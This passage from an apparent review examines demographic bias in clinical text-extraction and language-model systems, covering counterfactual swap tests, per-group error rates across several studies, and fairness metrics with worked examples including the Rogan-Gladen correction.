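Gemma used roughly 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health when the same person was described as a man. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". An extraction system reading the woman's summary could not recover the three diagnoses. Gemma also described men as "unable" to do something 373 times and women 276 times.

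Rickman checked whether Gemma had invented conditions for men or left them out for women. Across all four models, only 18 of almost 1.6 million possible cases involved an invented medical term, so most of the difference came from omission.

Llama 3 showed no significant difference by gender in any of the word counts. Gemma's results differed even though the two models came out in the same year and are similar in size, so a result for one language model is weak evidence about another. Both models are now old, and the texts were at most 500 words long, so newer models or longer records could give different results.

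Rickman also tested the tools for measuring tone before using them. One of the three gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original records, so Rickman dropped it. The same check could be useful for language models that grade extraction systems.

### Tests on newer models

Recent counterfactual tests in medicine mostly concern decisions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tests models from six families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) adds race and sex to clinical cases and checks whether the model's answer or explanation changes. The two triage studies test how models judge the urgency of a patient's need for care.

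Results from tests of clinical decisions don't transfer directly to extraction. A model could read every fact in a note correctly and still recommend weaker pain relief for one group. Some changes in decisions are also legitimate, because a patient's sex can be a good reason to change a diagnosis. In extraction, changing the patient's identity never changes the other facts stated in the note, so if a model extracts those facts differently from two versions, it has made an error in at least one of them.

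*DeVisE* (2025) makes such tests from hospital notes by changing one variable at a time, either the patient's age, gender or ethnicity or a vital sign such as heart rate. A good system should respond to the vital-sign edits, so one that ignores every edit would fail. The researchers also checked the original and edited notes by hand. They found no errors in the demographic replacements, but about 5% of the vital signs that a language model had extracted for the test were wrong. Without this check, some edits would have introduced errors into the notes.

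### Swaps that make no sense

Changing the patient's stated identity makes some notes implausible. If a researcher changes "woman" to "man" in a note about ovarian cancer, a system may treat the diagnosis as a mistake and leave it out. That omission would reflect the unlikely combination and wouldn't show how the system handles ordinary notes about men.

Most researchers exclude such cases. Rickman removed records that mentioned sex-specific body parts or domestic violence, and *EQUITRIAGE* leaves out pregnancy and complaints involving the testicles, ovaries, prostate or cervix. These exclusions make the pairs comparable, but the results then don't cover some of the care in which men and women differ most. Removing gendered words from the notes instead can delete clinical terms too. Anadria and colleagues point out that one such attempt deleted "prostate", "hysterectomy" and "osteoporosis".

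Xiao and colleagues put male and female names into the same notes without changing the pronouns. Most systems had higher recall when the name matched the gender of the surrounding text. They argue that software should handle mismatches because the records of transgender and non-binary patients may contain them. When they repeated the analysis using only matching names, the differences by race and name popularity remained.

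Swapping a patient's race can make a note implausible too, although this is harder to notice. The new name may clash with the patient's recorded language, religion or country of birth. Changing those details would make the note more consistent, but the researchers would no longer know which edit changed the AI's output.

### Gaps the test cannot detect

A flip rate of zero does not rule out a performance gap between patient groups. The Boston word list for social circumstances ignored names and pronouns, so swapping them would never have changed its output. But it missed terms such as "WIC" that appear mostly in notes about poorer patients. A swap leaves differences in wording, length and illness in the notes. Adam and colleagues' model could predict race from nursing notes even after the explicit words for race were removed.

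The test can also exaggerate a problem. Many research collections, including MIMIC, contain no real patient names, so a system's sensitivity to names can't affect its results there. Sensitivity to stated race can affect results only on notes that mention race.

Researchers can separate the effect of identity words from other differences between notes by combining a swap with a comparison of real notes. Suppose a system finds 87% of the facts in group A's real notes and 78% in group B's. If researchers put group A's names and pronouns into group B's notes and the system then finds 79%, the identity words account for 1 point of the 9-point gap. The other 8 points come from differences in the notes' content and wording, which a swap alone would have missed.

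## Error rates by patient group in tested systems

Researchers have scored only a few systems separately by patient group on real notes. They found a large gap by race in software that detects opioid misuse, and little or no gap in software that reads cancer pathology reports. Some systems made more errors on notes about older patients, and accuracy often varied with the hospital or other source of the notes. Many of these systems classify whole notes or patients instead of marking spans of text, but recall and precision mean the same thing for them.

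### Opioid and alcohol misuse

*Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier* (2021) examined software that reads hospital notes for signs of opioid misuse. The software's false-negative rate, the share of patients with opioid misuse that it missed, was 0.32 for Black patients and 0.17 for White patients.

The researchers used 1,000 records from the classifier's original dataset and 53,974 from a later validation, covering two health systems. They compared error rates for Black, Hispanic, White and other patients using bootstrapped confidence intervals. These are calculated by drawing many random samples from the data, recalculating the error rate in each, and taking the range that contains 95% of the results.

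The researchers fitted a simpler model to imitate the classifier and show which words drove its predictions. "Heroin" and "substance abuse" were among the top terms across groups, so the classifier relied on at least some of the same words for Black and White patients. But the Black patients the classifier missed had higher risk scores for readmission and death than the White patients it missed, and a higher risk score for death than the Black patients it found. Notes about very ill patients may mostly cover other problems and mention drug use only briefly, but the risk scores alone can't establish this.

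Some of the misses may also reflect missing documentation, because researchers first validated the classifier at the second health system against its patients' drug misuse screening results.

The classifier gives each patient a score between 0 and 1 and flags those above a cutoff. *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* reports that, for all patients together, raising the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.55 reduced sensitivity from 78% (95% confidence interval 74% to 81%) to 64% (60% to 68%), while precision rose only from 72% to 77%. If a classifier's scores are even slightly too low for one group, sensitivity for that group can therefore fall sharply.

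Recalibration adjusts scores so that they better match how often patients actually have the condition. A common version uses the log-odds of the score, the logarithm of p / (1 − p):

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The intercept, a, moves all the scores up or down, and the slope, b, spreads them out or pulls them together. For the opioid classifier, recalibration after training eliminated the gap in false-negative rates and changed the groups' other error rates only a little.

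Recalibration helped much less with a similar classifier of unhealthy alcohol use. Among trauma patients, the classifier underestimated risk for Hispanic patients compared with non-Hispanic White patients. Among medical and surgical inpatients, it underestimated risk for Black patients compared with White patients, and for patients aged 18 to 44 compared with older patients. Adjusting the intercept, the slope or both brought little or no improvement.

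Recalibration doesn't change the order of patients within a group as long as b is positive, which may explain the different results. If many patients with unhealthy alcohol use score lower than patients without it, moving the group's scores can reduce misses only by adding false positives. Fixing the order requires better notes or a better model.

*Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*, a review, describes such comparisons as uncommon. It identified an AI screening tool already in use for only one of the three conditions, opioid use disorder.

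### Opposite gaps in one system

A system can miss more of one kind of fact for a group and less of another. He, Moldenhauer and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Information Extraction From Notes of Veterans With Lymphoid Malignancies*, wrote rules to extract five kinds of fact from the notes of US veterans with cancers such as lymphoma and multiple myeloma. They tested the rules on 89 notes about White patients and 106 about Black patients, and accepted any overlap between the system's span and the annotator's:

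| Fact | White: mentions | Precision | Recall | Black: mentions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary diagnosis | 277 | 70% | 93% | 485 | 60% | 85% |
| Substance use | 104 | 65% | 61% | 148 | 66% | 76% |
| Cancer stage | 71 | 94% | 69% | 116 | 85% | 60% |
| Performance status (how active the patient can be) | 54 | 96% | 96% | 73 | 85% | 96% |
| Environmental exposure | 29 | 72% | 62% | 5 | 50% | 60% |

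Recall for diagnoses was 8 percentage points lower for Black veterans than for White veterans, and recall for substance use was 15 points higher. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.001 and p = 0.02). Recall across all five kinds of fact combined was about 82% for White veterans and 81% for Black veterans, so reporting only the total for each group would have shown almost no gap.

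The 9-point difference in recall for cancer stage was not statistically significant, although it was slightly larger than the difference for diagnoses. There were far fewer mentions of stage than of diagnoses. A rough 95% confidence interval from the published counts runs from recall 5 points higher for Black veterans to 23 points higher for White veterans, so the result is compatible with no gap or a large one.

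The significant results are also less certain than their p-values suggest. The chi-square test that He and colleagues used treats every mention as independent, but the notes about Black veterans contained more than four diagnosis mentions each on average. If a clinician repeats an abbreviation that the rules don't cover, that one gap produces several misses.

The way the researchers chose the notes makes it harder to attribute the differences to race. They began with randomly selected notes, then added notes containing keywords such as "Agent Orange", a herbicide used in the Vietnam War. They also built the second test set separately to include more Black patients. The two sets could differ in their hospitals, authors and types of note, and writing habits vary across the Department of Veterans Affairs' 173 medical centers.

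The mix of cancers could also differ between the groups. One missed diagnosis was written as "MM", short for multiple myeloma, which is more common among Black Americans than White Americans. If the rules handle that abbreviation poorly, they will miss more diagnoses for Black veterans. The rules also deliberately ignore diagnoses that appear in checkbox templates or still need confirmation, so scores could differ if one group's notes contain such text more often.

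The reference standard was less reliable for substance use than for diagnoses. When two annotators marked the same 100 notes during development, they agreed with an F1 of 0.76 on substance use and 0.84 on diagnoses. The higher recall for Black veterans' substance use could partly reflect inconsistent annotation.

### Small or no gaps in cancer and epilepsy records

*Evaluating algorithmic bias on biomarker classification of breast cancer pathology reports* (2025) describes by far the largest comparison. The researchers used 594,875 reports on 178,121 tumors from six US cancer registries, which record cancer cases in a state or region. They trained two models to classify tumors by three test results that help determine treatment: estrogen receptor, progesterone receptor and HER2.

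They compared groups using the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates for each possible answer so that the most common answer doesn't dominate. With two possible answers, it is

balanced error rate = (false-negative rate + false-positive rate) / 2

The researchers then divided one group's rate by another's and treated a ratio above 1.25 as a sign of bias. The ratios stayed below 1.25 in comparisons by race, Hispanic ethnicity, age and socioeconomic status, but exceeded it in comparisons by registry. The models were most accurate on reports from Seattle, which had contributed the most data.

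Error rates can differ between groups even when their ratio is below 1.25. If one group had a balanced error rate of 4%, another could have a rate of 4.9% and still pass. The balanced error rate can also hide a difference if one group has more misses and the other has more false positives. The researchers partly addressed this by calculating three other fairness measures, including one that compares recall, and found no significant differences there either.

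A system that the British Columbia Cancer Registry in Canada has used since January 2024 produced a similar result. In *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models*, Gondara, Simkin and colleagues (2024) trained two language models to decide whether a pathology report describes a tumor that the registry must record. The combined system classifies a tumor as reportable if either model does, which reduces misses but increases false positives.

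The combined system found 98% of reportable tumors in both White and non-White patients, and 98% in women and 97% in men. It correctly rejected 91% of reports without reportable tumors for White patients and 92% for non-White patients. The non-White group had about 1,270 reports, enough to make a very large gap between the two racial groups unlikely.

The comparison by ethnicity is weaker than the one by sex because the registry doesn't record ethnicity. Gondara and colleagues estimated it from patients' names, using software that made a prediction for only 11,576 of the 30,400 test reports. Wrong predictions mix White and non-White patients and make any gap between them look smaller. Combining all non-White patients could also hide a problem affecting one ethnic group. The models receive only reports that older, rule-based software has flagged as possible reportable tumors, so the test doesn't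 cover tumors that the older software misses.

Pathology reports may be a relatively easy case because they leave less room for documentation to differ between patient groups than notes about a patient's drinking or home life do. Pathologists usually describe tissue samples without meeting the patient, and test results such as estrogen receptor status have standard wording.

Researchers at a US epilepsy center tested a language model that identifies whether a patient is free of seizures from clinic notes written by doctors who had met the patient. On notes that people had annotated by hand, the model's accuracy did not differ by race, ethnicity, sex, income or insurance. The researchers then ran the model on 84,675 visits by 25,612 patients, but they tested for bias only on the annotated notes.

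### Age

The clearest evidence of an age gap in extraction comes from chest X-ray reports. *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024) tested four tools that read a radiologist's report and label it for 14 conditions. Developers use such labels to train AI systems that read X-ray images. Three radiologists provided the reference standard for 3,665 reports from Indiana University and 692 from MIMIC, the Boston collection, which were selected to balance age, sex, and race and ethnicity.

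CheXpert (rule-based), RadReportAnnotator (a trained neural network) and cTAKES (a combination of the two) had their highest error rates on reports about patients over 80, averaging 15.8% (± 5.0). GPT-4's error rate was highest for patients aged 60 to 80, at 8.3%. Error rates differed significantly by age for every tool on both sets of reports, except for RadReportAnnotator on the Boston reports.

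Older patients' reports probably mention more diseases, old injuries and uncertain findings, so more of the 14 answers are hard. The error rates also include easy "absent" answers, so the tools could have missed much more than 15.8% of real findings.

GPT-4's lower error rate also can't be strictly compared with the other tools' rates, because the researchers did not score every tool on the same number of answers. For the Indiana reports, the accuracy figures cover 51,310 answers from CheXpert, 48,342 from GPT-4 and 23,829 from RadReportAnnotator. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may make fewer errors in every age group.

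Recent models show an age gap in diagnosis, a task that combines extraction with medical reasoning. *EarlyDx* gives F1 scores for four systems that propose diagnoses from the records available when an emergency patient is admitted:

| Age | Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the task | Nemotron-550B | GLM-5.2 | OpenBioLLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–40 | 80.2% | 49.2% | 47.6% | 24.6% |
| 41–60 | 78.5% | 37.5% | 37.4% | 17.6% |
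| 61–75 | 74.1% | 35.5% | 31.4% | 15.4% |
| 76 and over | 71.8% | 34.6% | 29.5% | 15.7% |

Scores fell with patient age for all four systems, apart from a tiny rise for OpenBioLLM in the oldest group. GLM-5.2 scored 18 points lower on the oldest group than on the youngest, while the model trained on the task scored 8 points lower. The benchmark's training data can't be the only cause, because three of the systems weren't trained on it.

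The researchers suggest that older patients are harder to diagnose because they have more illnesses and more diagnoses per visit (1.72, versus 1.42 in the youngest group). The number of diagnoses alone is not a convincing explanation, since each correct diagnosis counts toward F1. The untrained models also tend to list too many diagnoses, so having more correct answers to match should raise their precision. A long medical history may be a bigger problem, because it contains more old conditions that a model could mistake for the reason for the visit.

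Only 43% of the diagnoses used for scoring appear word for word in the record, and the models have to infer many of the others. Scoring only the word-for-word diagnoses for each age group would come closer to testing extraction.

Older patients don't always have the worst results. The alcohol classifier underestimated risk for younger inpatients, and the breast cancer models showed no significant bias by age.

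There is even less evidence about children. In *Can Modern NLP Systems Reliably Annotate Chest Radiography Exams?*, Hegde, Ninan and colleagues (2025) ran six systems on 95,008 chest X-ray reports from a children's hospital. Four were commercial products from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and John Snow Labs. The others were CheXpert and CheXbert, a related tool based on BERT. The commercial systems extracted between 7.8 and 12.4 disease-related terms per report, so the choice of product greatly affected how much information was extracted.

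The researchers had no human reference standard for these reports, so they took the majority answer of the six systems as correct and counted a case as uncertain if there was no majority. Agreement with this answer ranged from 50% for Amazon's system to 76% for John Snow Labs'. CheXpert and CheXbert both scored 56%. After the researchers excluded reports on which all six systems marked a disease as absent, the average kappa between systems was only 0.35.

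These figures measure agreement among the systems, so a mistake that most of them share would count as correct. CheXpert's 56% also isn't comparable to its accuracy of over 90% on the Indiana and Boston reports, because those tests used radiologists' answers and a different scoring method. The study gives good reason to check these tools on children's reports before using them, but it doesn't show that they perform worse on children than on adults.

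### Sex and gender identity

Differences between men and women have been small in most of these tests. Neither the epilepsy model nor the cancer registry system showed a meaningful gap. In *EarlyDx*, all four systems scored higher for men, by 0.1 to 3.2 points, but they read many of the same records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. In the MedExACT test of medical decisions, systems scored higher on notes about women.

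*Comparison of Large Language Models Versus Traditional Information Extraction Methods* (2024) compares a language model trained on COVID-19 notes with BioMedICUS, a rule-based system, on notes about long COVID. Both had slightly higher recall, precision and F1 for men, whether a symptom was recorded as present or ruled out.

The results by race were less consistent. For symptoms that patients had, both systems did best on notes about patients recorded as White or "Other". For symptoms that the notes ruled out, as in "no fever", the language model did worse in every racial group, and particularly for Asian patients. The researchers describe this as demographic bias. But the test included only about 150 patients, so a few notes could account for the results in the smaller groups.

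Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) found a much larger gap in *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, a study of transgender, non-binary and other gender-expansive patients. They trained models to identify notes containing stigmatizing language. They also counted misgendering, meaning pronouns or other words that conflict with the gender identity stated in the same note. Of the 754 notes they took from MIMIC, they kept 151 for testing.

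The false-positive rate here is the share of notes without stigmatizing language that a model wrongly flags. The table compares the researchers' best model, based on Longformer, which can read long notes, with an ordinary BERT model. The false-positive rates follow from the published counts and scores:

| Model and score | Other patients (79 notes) | Gender-expansive patients (72 notes) |
|---|---|---|
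| Longformer: recall | 85.0% | 77.8% |
| Longformer: precision | 73.9% | 83.3% |
| Longformer: F1 | 79.1% | 80.5% |
| Longformer: false-positive rate | 10.2% | 25.9% |
| BERT: recall | 65.0% | 82.2% |
| BERT: precision | 72.2% | 72.5% |
| BERT: F1 | 68.4% | 77.1% |
| BERT: false-positive rate | 8.5% | 51.9% |

Longformer's F1 was almost the same for both groups, but it missed more stigmatizing notes about gender-expansive patients and wrongly flagged a larger share of their notes without stigmatizing language. Its precision was still higher for gender-expansive patients because stigmatizing language was much more common in their notes (45 of 72, compared with 20 of 79 for the other group). BERT found more of the stigmatizing notes about gender-expansive patients than Longformer did, but it also wrongly flagged over half of their other notes.

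Misgendering accounts for much of the gap. It occurs almost only in notes about gender-expansive patients, and a model has to compare words in different parts of a note to detect it. When Xue and colleagues left misgendering out of the definition and retrained the models, Longformer's gap in false-positive rates was under 4 percentage points.

Giving the two groups different cutoffs, chosen using the training notes, reduced Longformer's gap in false-positive rates on the test notes from 15.8 points to 6.7. The gap in recall nearly disappeared, and total accuracy hardly changed, at 126 correct notes instead of 125.

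This improvement was measured on very few notes. Longformer's original false-positive rates came from 7 wrong flags among 27 notes and 6 among 59, so a single note about a gender-expansive patient changes that group's rate by almost 4 percentage points. The researchers also split the notes into training and test sets without keeping each patient's notes together. A model may have trained on one note about a patient and been tested on another, which can make its scores too high.

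To use separate cutoffs, a hospital would need to know which patients are gender-expansive. Xue and colleagues had to search the notes for words such as "transgender" and "nonbinary" because the recorded gender often reflects the sex assigned at birth. Their results therefore apply to patients whose notes mention their gender identity, and these patients may differ from those whose notes don't mention it.

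### Notes in other languages

*EarlyDx* compares results by the patient's language, using records written in English. All four systems scored higher for English-speaking patients, by 0.1 to 4.1 points, but fewer than 150 encounters involved patients who spoke another language.

For the language of the note, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PAINT*, tested extraction in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese. They combined three openly available language models and asked whether each record mentioned pain and whether the patient actually had it. "She has no pain" counts as a yes for the first question and a no for the second. Two clinicians per dataset each checked 100 records. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no":

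| Type of record | Language | Pain mentioned | Patient has pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | English | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Intensive-care discharge summaries | English | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Cancer reports | Spanish | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Hospital records | Portuguese | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Medication incident reports | Japanese | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The English records did not have the highest scores on either question. However, the type of record differs by language, and a conversation may be harder to interpret than a short incident report, so the table can't show which language is easiest for the models.

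The combined system gives no answer on pain when its three models disagree. They disagreed on 31.8% of the Brazilian hospital records, so the high scores for Portuguese exclude nearly a third of the collection. The excluded records are probably harder. In a separate set of medical exam questions with a complete reference standard, the three models, their majority vote and GPT-5 all scored 0.75 or lower on whether the patient had pain in cases where the three models disagreed.

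The exam questions allow a somewhat fairer comparison because they are the same type of text in every language. On all the questions, GPT-5's score for identifying whether the patient had pain was 0.89 in Portuguese, 0.93 in Spanish, 0.95 in English and 0.97 in Japanese. The three smaller models also did worst in Portuguese and best in Japanese. The models were not consistently better in English, but language may not explain the differences because the exams come from different countries and contain different cases.

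Yes-or-no questions about pain are fairly simple, and prompted language models did much worse on the detailed spans in the Japanese tests described earlier. The earlier comparison of English, Dutch and Czech reports covered six tasks, so it is broader evidence of consistent performance across languages.

### Which gaps appear most often

Eight of the comparisons above concern race or ethnicity. The opioid and alcohol classifiers and the veterans' system had clear gaps, while the COVID symptom results were mixed and came from a small sample. The breast cancer models, the Canadian registry system, the epilepsy model and the diagnosis benchmark showed no clear gap. All three systems with clear gaps extract information about substance use, but the veterans' system also missed more diagnoses for Black patients, so the gaps aren't limited to substance use.

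Age gaps appeared in three of four comparisons among adults, but not always in the same direction. Sex made little difference except in the comparison involving gender-expansive patients. These counts are only a rough guide, because the studies used different scores and a gap in one task may not occur in another.

Performance varied with the source of the notes in every study here that compared sources within one type of record. The best evidence is from the breast cancer reports, because the researchers used the same models and the same 1.25 threshold to compare registries and patient groups. Only the differences between registries exceeded the threshold. In the chest X-ray study, RadReportAnnotator's accuracy was 82.9% on the Indiana reports and 92.2% on the Boston ones. The COVID language model performed about as well as the rules on long-COVID notes from Minnesota, where most of its training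 notes came from. It did worse than the rules on acute COVID notes from the Mayo Clinic, where it missed 54% of the positive mentions of fever.

When patient groups use different hospitals, differences between the hospitals' records can also create or hide gaps in error rates between the groups. The veterans' data are especially prone to this problem because the notes came from many hospitals and the researchers assembled the two test sets separately. The diagnosis benchmark avoids it by using one hospital, but its age groups still differ in illness. The epilepsy study covers one disease at one center, so its null result is easier to interpret, although it may not apply to other conditions.

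Comparing patient groups within the same hospital, disease and type of note would separate some of these causes. Most of the datasets are too small to divide that finely. The breast cancer collection has nearly 600,000 reports and may be large enough for comparisons by race within each registry.

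## Which error rate to compare, and what unequal errors do to later use

Which patient group appears worse off can depend on the score used. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* examined an index that predicts which hospital patients will get worse. Its precision for patients under 60 was 1.56 times its precision for older patients, but its sensitivity (recall) was 0.56 times as high. Extraction systems can produce the same conflict, so the right score to compare depends on what a hospital will do with the extracted data.

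### Matching the score to the use

A hospital that sends nurses to patients who live alone should compare recall across patient groups. Each patient the system misses goes without a visit, while a false entry leads to little more than a phone call.

Precision matters more for alerts, because clinicians may start ignoring them if most are false. It also matters for labels that could count against a patient, such as drug use. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) reports that language models tend to infer drug use from mentions of smoking or alcohol, and that their performance differs by gender. Prompting the models to reason explicitly from the evidence in the note reduced these errors.

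A clinician can use precision to judge how far to trust a label of drug use. But a patient who doesn't use drugs has more reason to care about the false-positive rate, the share of such patients whom the system wrongly labels. The two can differ greatly between groups, as a worked example below shows.

Researchers estimating how common something is need to know about both kinds of error, since misses lower the estimate and false positives raise it. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) warns that a high F1 is not enough for this purpose, because a system can score well on it while performing poorly on negative cases.

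Sun, Bhave and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Phenotype Definitions for Algorithmic Fairness*, recommend choosing which error rate to prioritize before building the system. They studied phenotype definitions, rules for selecting patients with a given disease from medical records. Researchers usually validate these rules by checking a sample of the patients they select, which gives precision but not recall. In one review of 33 validation studies for heart attacks, all 33 reported precision, 11 reported recall and 5 reported specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom the rules correctly leave out. Studies that report only precision can't show whether a definition misses more patients in one group.

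### Three definitions of equal performance

Research on algorithmic fairness has names for the main comparisons:

| Definition | What must be equal between groups |
|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recall |
| Equalized odds | Recall and the false-positive rate |
| Predictive parity | Precision |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds. For two groups, equalized odds requires that

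P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Equal opportunity requires P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) to be the same for every group a, where Ŷ is the system's answer, Y is the true answer and A is the patient's group. This means that the system must find a true fact equally often in each group, and the requirement covers only patients for whom the fact is true. Hardt and colleagues had in mind cases where a positive answer is an advantage, such as a loan for someone who would repay it. In extraction, equal opportunity therefore suits programs that offer help to the patients they flag.

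Equalized odds works for yes-or-no questions but not for span extraction, which has no countable true negatives and therefore no false-positive rate. Researchers could instead count false extractions per note or per 1,000 words.

A fourth definition, demographic parity, requires the system to flag the same share of each group. This is a poor fit for extraction. If 20% of one group and 5% of another have unstable housing, a system that makes no errors would violate demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues reject it partly for this reason.

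### How prevalence changes precision and F1

A fact's prevalence, or base rate, is the share of patients for whom it is true. Precision depends on it:

precision = recall × p / [recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

where p is the prevalence. Consider a system that detects unstable housing with 80% recall and 95% specificity in both groups, but suppose that the problem is four times as common in group A:

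| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Patients with unstable housing | 2,000 | 500 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,600 | 400 |
| Wrongly flagged | 400 | 475 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 46% |
| F1 | 80% | 58% |

The system satisfies equalized odds because a patient's chance of a correct answer depends only on whether the patient has unstable housing, regardless of group. But its F1 is 22 points lower for group B. Group B has more patients without unstable housing, so the same 5% false-positive rate produces more false flags, and there are fewer correct ones.

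*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) writes F1 in terms of recall, specificity and prevalence, and the formula gives the same 0.80 and 0.58. *meval* (2025) concludes that precision-recall curves, and scores derived from them such as F1, are not meaningfully comparable between samples with different prevalence. Macro-F1 has the same weakness.

Differences in prevalence can also hide a gap in error rates. In the study by Xue and colleagues, Longformer's F1 was about 80% for both gender-expansive and other patients, even though its false-positive rates differed, because stigmatizing language was more common in gender-expansive patients' notes. If it had been only as common as in the other patients' notes, the same error rates would have given the gender-expansive group an F1 of about 61%.

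Span systems have a similar problem, because precision can be lower for a group whose notes contain fewer facts. Say a system has 80% recall and makes two false extractions per note in both groups. If group A's notes contain 20 facts each, precision is 16/18, or 89%. If group B's notes contain five each, precision is 4/6, or 67%.

F1 scores, whether equal or not, are therefore weak evidence about whether a system handles one group's notes worse than another's. Recall and the false-positive rate are better suited to that question. Low precision is still a problem for people who use the output, though. A clinician who acts on the housing flags will find that more than half of those for group B are wrong, whatever the reason.

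### Why the definitions conflict

Could a better design give both groups equal recall, equal false-positive rates and equal precision? Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that an imperfect system generally can't do this when prevalence differs. The proof rests on one equation:

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If precision and recall are the same in both groups but prevalence p differs, the false-positive rates must differ too. To reach 80% precision for group B at 80% recall, the housing system could wrongly flag only 100 of the 9,500 patients without the problem, a false-positive rate of 1.1% compared with 5% in group A. At a 5% rate, precision for group B could not rise above 51% even if the system found every patient with unstable housing.

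Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the high-risk label was equally precise for both groups. These claims were compatible because the groups had different reoffending rates in the data, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Chouldechova analyzes harm in cases where a high score brings a stricter penalty, and notes that in other programs it brings support. A "yes" extracted from a medical record can likewise help or harm the patient, depending on who acts on it.

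Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that return a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the patients in each group who receive a score of 0.7, for example, 70% have the condition.
- Balance for the positive class: patients who have the condition receive the same average score in both groups.
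- Balance for the negative class: patients who don't have it also receive the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the system predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. To see why, let x be the average score of patients with the condition and y the average score of those without it. In a calibrated system, the average score of the whole group equals the prevalence:

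p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, so y = (1 − x) × p / (1 − p)

If x is 0.8 in both groups, y must be 0.05 where prevalence is 20% and about 0.01 where it is 5%. The two values of y can match only if x is 1, which makes y zero and the predictions perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately satisfying the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

*The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) points out that precision and recall can still both be equal across groups if the false-positive rates differ, and that the conflict between the definitions becomes milder as errors become rarer. With 98% recall and 99.5% specificity, for example, the housing system's precision would be 98% for group A and 91% for group B, a gap of 7 points instead of 34.

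Perfect prediction would resolve the conflict, and this matters more for extraction than for criminal justice because extraction systems can come much closer to it. Nobody can know for certain whether a defendant will reoffend, but the answer to an extraction question is usually in the note, where a careful reader can find it. Until extraction systems get that close, developers have to decide which inequality would do the least harm in the intended use.

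### How unequal errors create and hide disparities

Errors that occur at different rates in different groups are called differential misclassification, and they can mislead researchers who use extracted data to compare patients. The share of patients flagged by a system is

measured share = recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

The table applies this to a system with 98% specificity in both groups, but with lower recall in group B:

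| | True share | Recall | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20.0% | 90% | 19.6% |
| Group B, equal need | 20.0% | 70% | 15.6% |
| Group B, greater need | 25.9% | 70% | 19.6% |

In the second row, for instance, food insecurity would appear 4 points less common in group B, although the two groups have the same need. In the third row, group B has a greater need, but the measured shares are equal. A health system that divided its food assistance budget by the measured shares would give group B too little in both cases.

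Reporting only precision would probably hide the 20-point gap in recall. When the true shares are equal, precision is 92% for group A and 90% for group B.

Even equal error rates don't guarantee an accurate comparison. If the true shares in two groups are 10% and 20%, a system with 80% recall and 95% specificity in both will measure 12.5% and 20%. These equal errors shrink the difference from 10 points to 7.5, but they can't create a difference where none exists or reverse a real one.

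Swerdel and Dymshyts (2023), in *Examining differential measurement error due to race, age, and sex*, found that error rates often differ between patient groups. They evaluated rules that identify eight mental disorders from coded records, not text, in three large US databases. In one database, sensitivity for post-traumatic stress disorder was 73% for women and 65% for men. For schizoaffective disorder, sensitivity was 39% for patients over 65 and 74% for younger patients. It was 71% for Black patients and 58% for White patients, so if the disorder were equally common in both groups, this difference alone would make it look about 22% more common in Black patients.

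The direction of the difference depended on the disorder, and for anxiety, sensitivity was lower for Black patients than for White patients. Precision differed much less by sex and race than sensitivity did, which is another reason not to rely on precision alone. The comparisons are somewhat uncertain because a predictive model, not a review of each patient's chart, estimated the true diagnoses. If that model is less accurate for some groups, the measured differences could be too large or too small.

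Unequal data can also affect predictions about individual patients. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examined a risk model that used family history, which was underreported more for some racial groups than for others. A version that ignored race underestimated risk for Black participants. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk under that version, and 74.4% under a version that adjusted for race. Other factors related to race may have contributed, although the result held after the researchers added standard clinical and demographic variables. An extraction system that missed more family history for one group could cause the same kind of error.

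### Correcting the estimates

If researchers know a system's recall and specificity in each group, they can work backward from the measured share to the true one. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the standard formula:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the groups with equal need, this gives

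- Group A: (0.196 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.20
- Group B: (0.156 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.20

and the false disparity disappears. The correction has to use each group's own error rates. With the average recall of 80% for both groups, the formula would return 22.6% and 17.4%, which widens the false gap from 4 points to 5.

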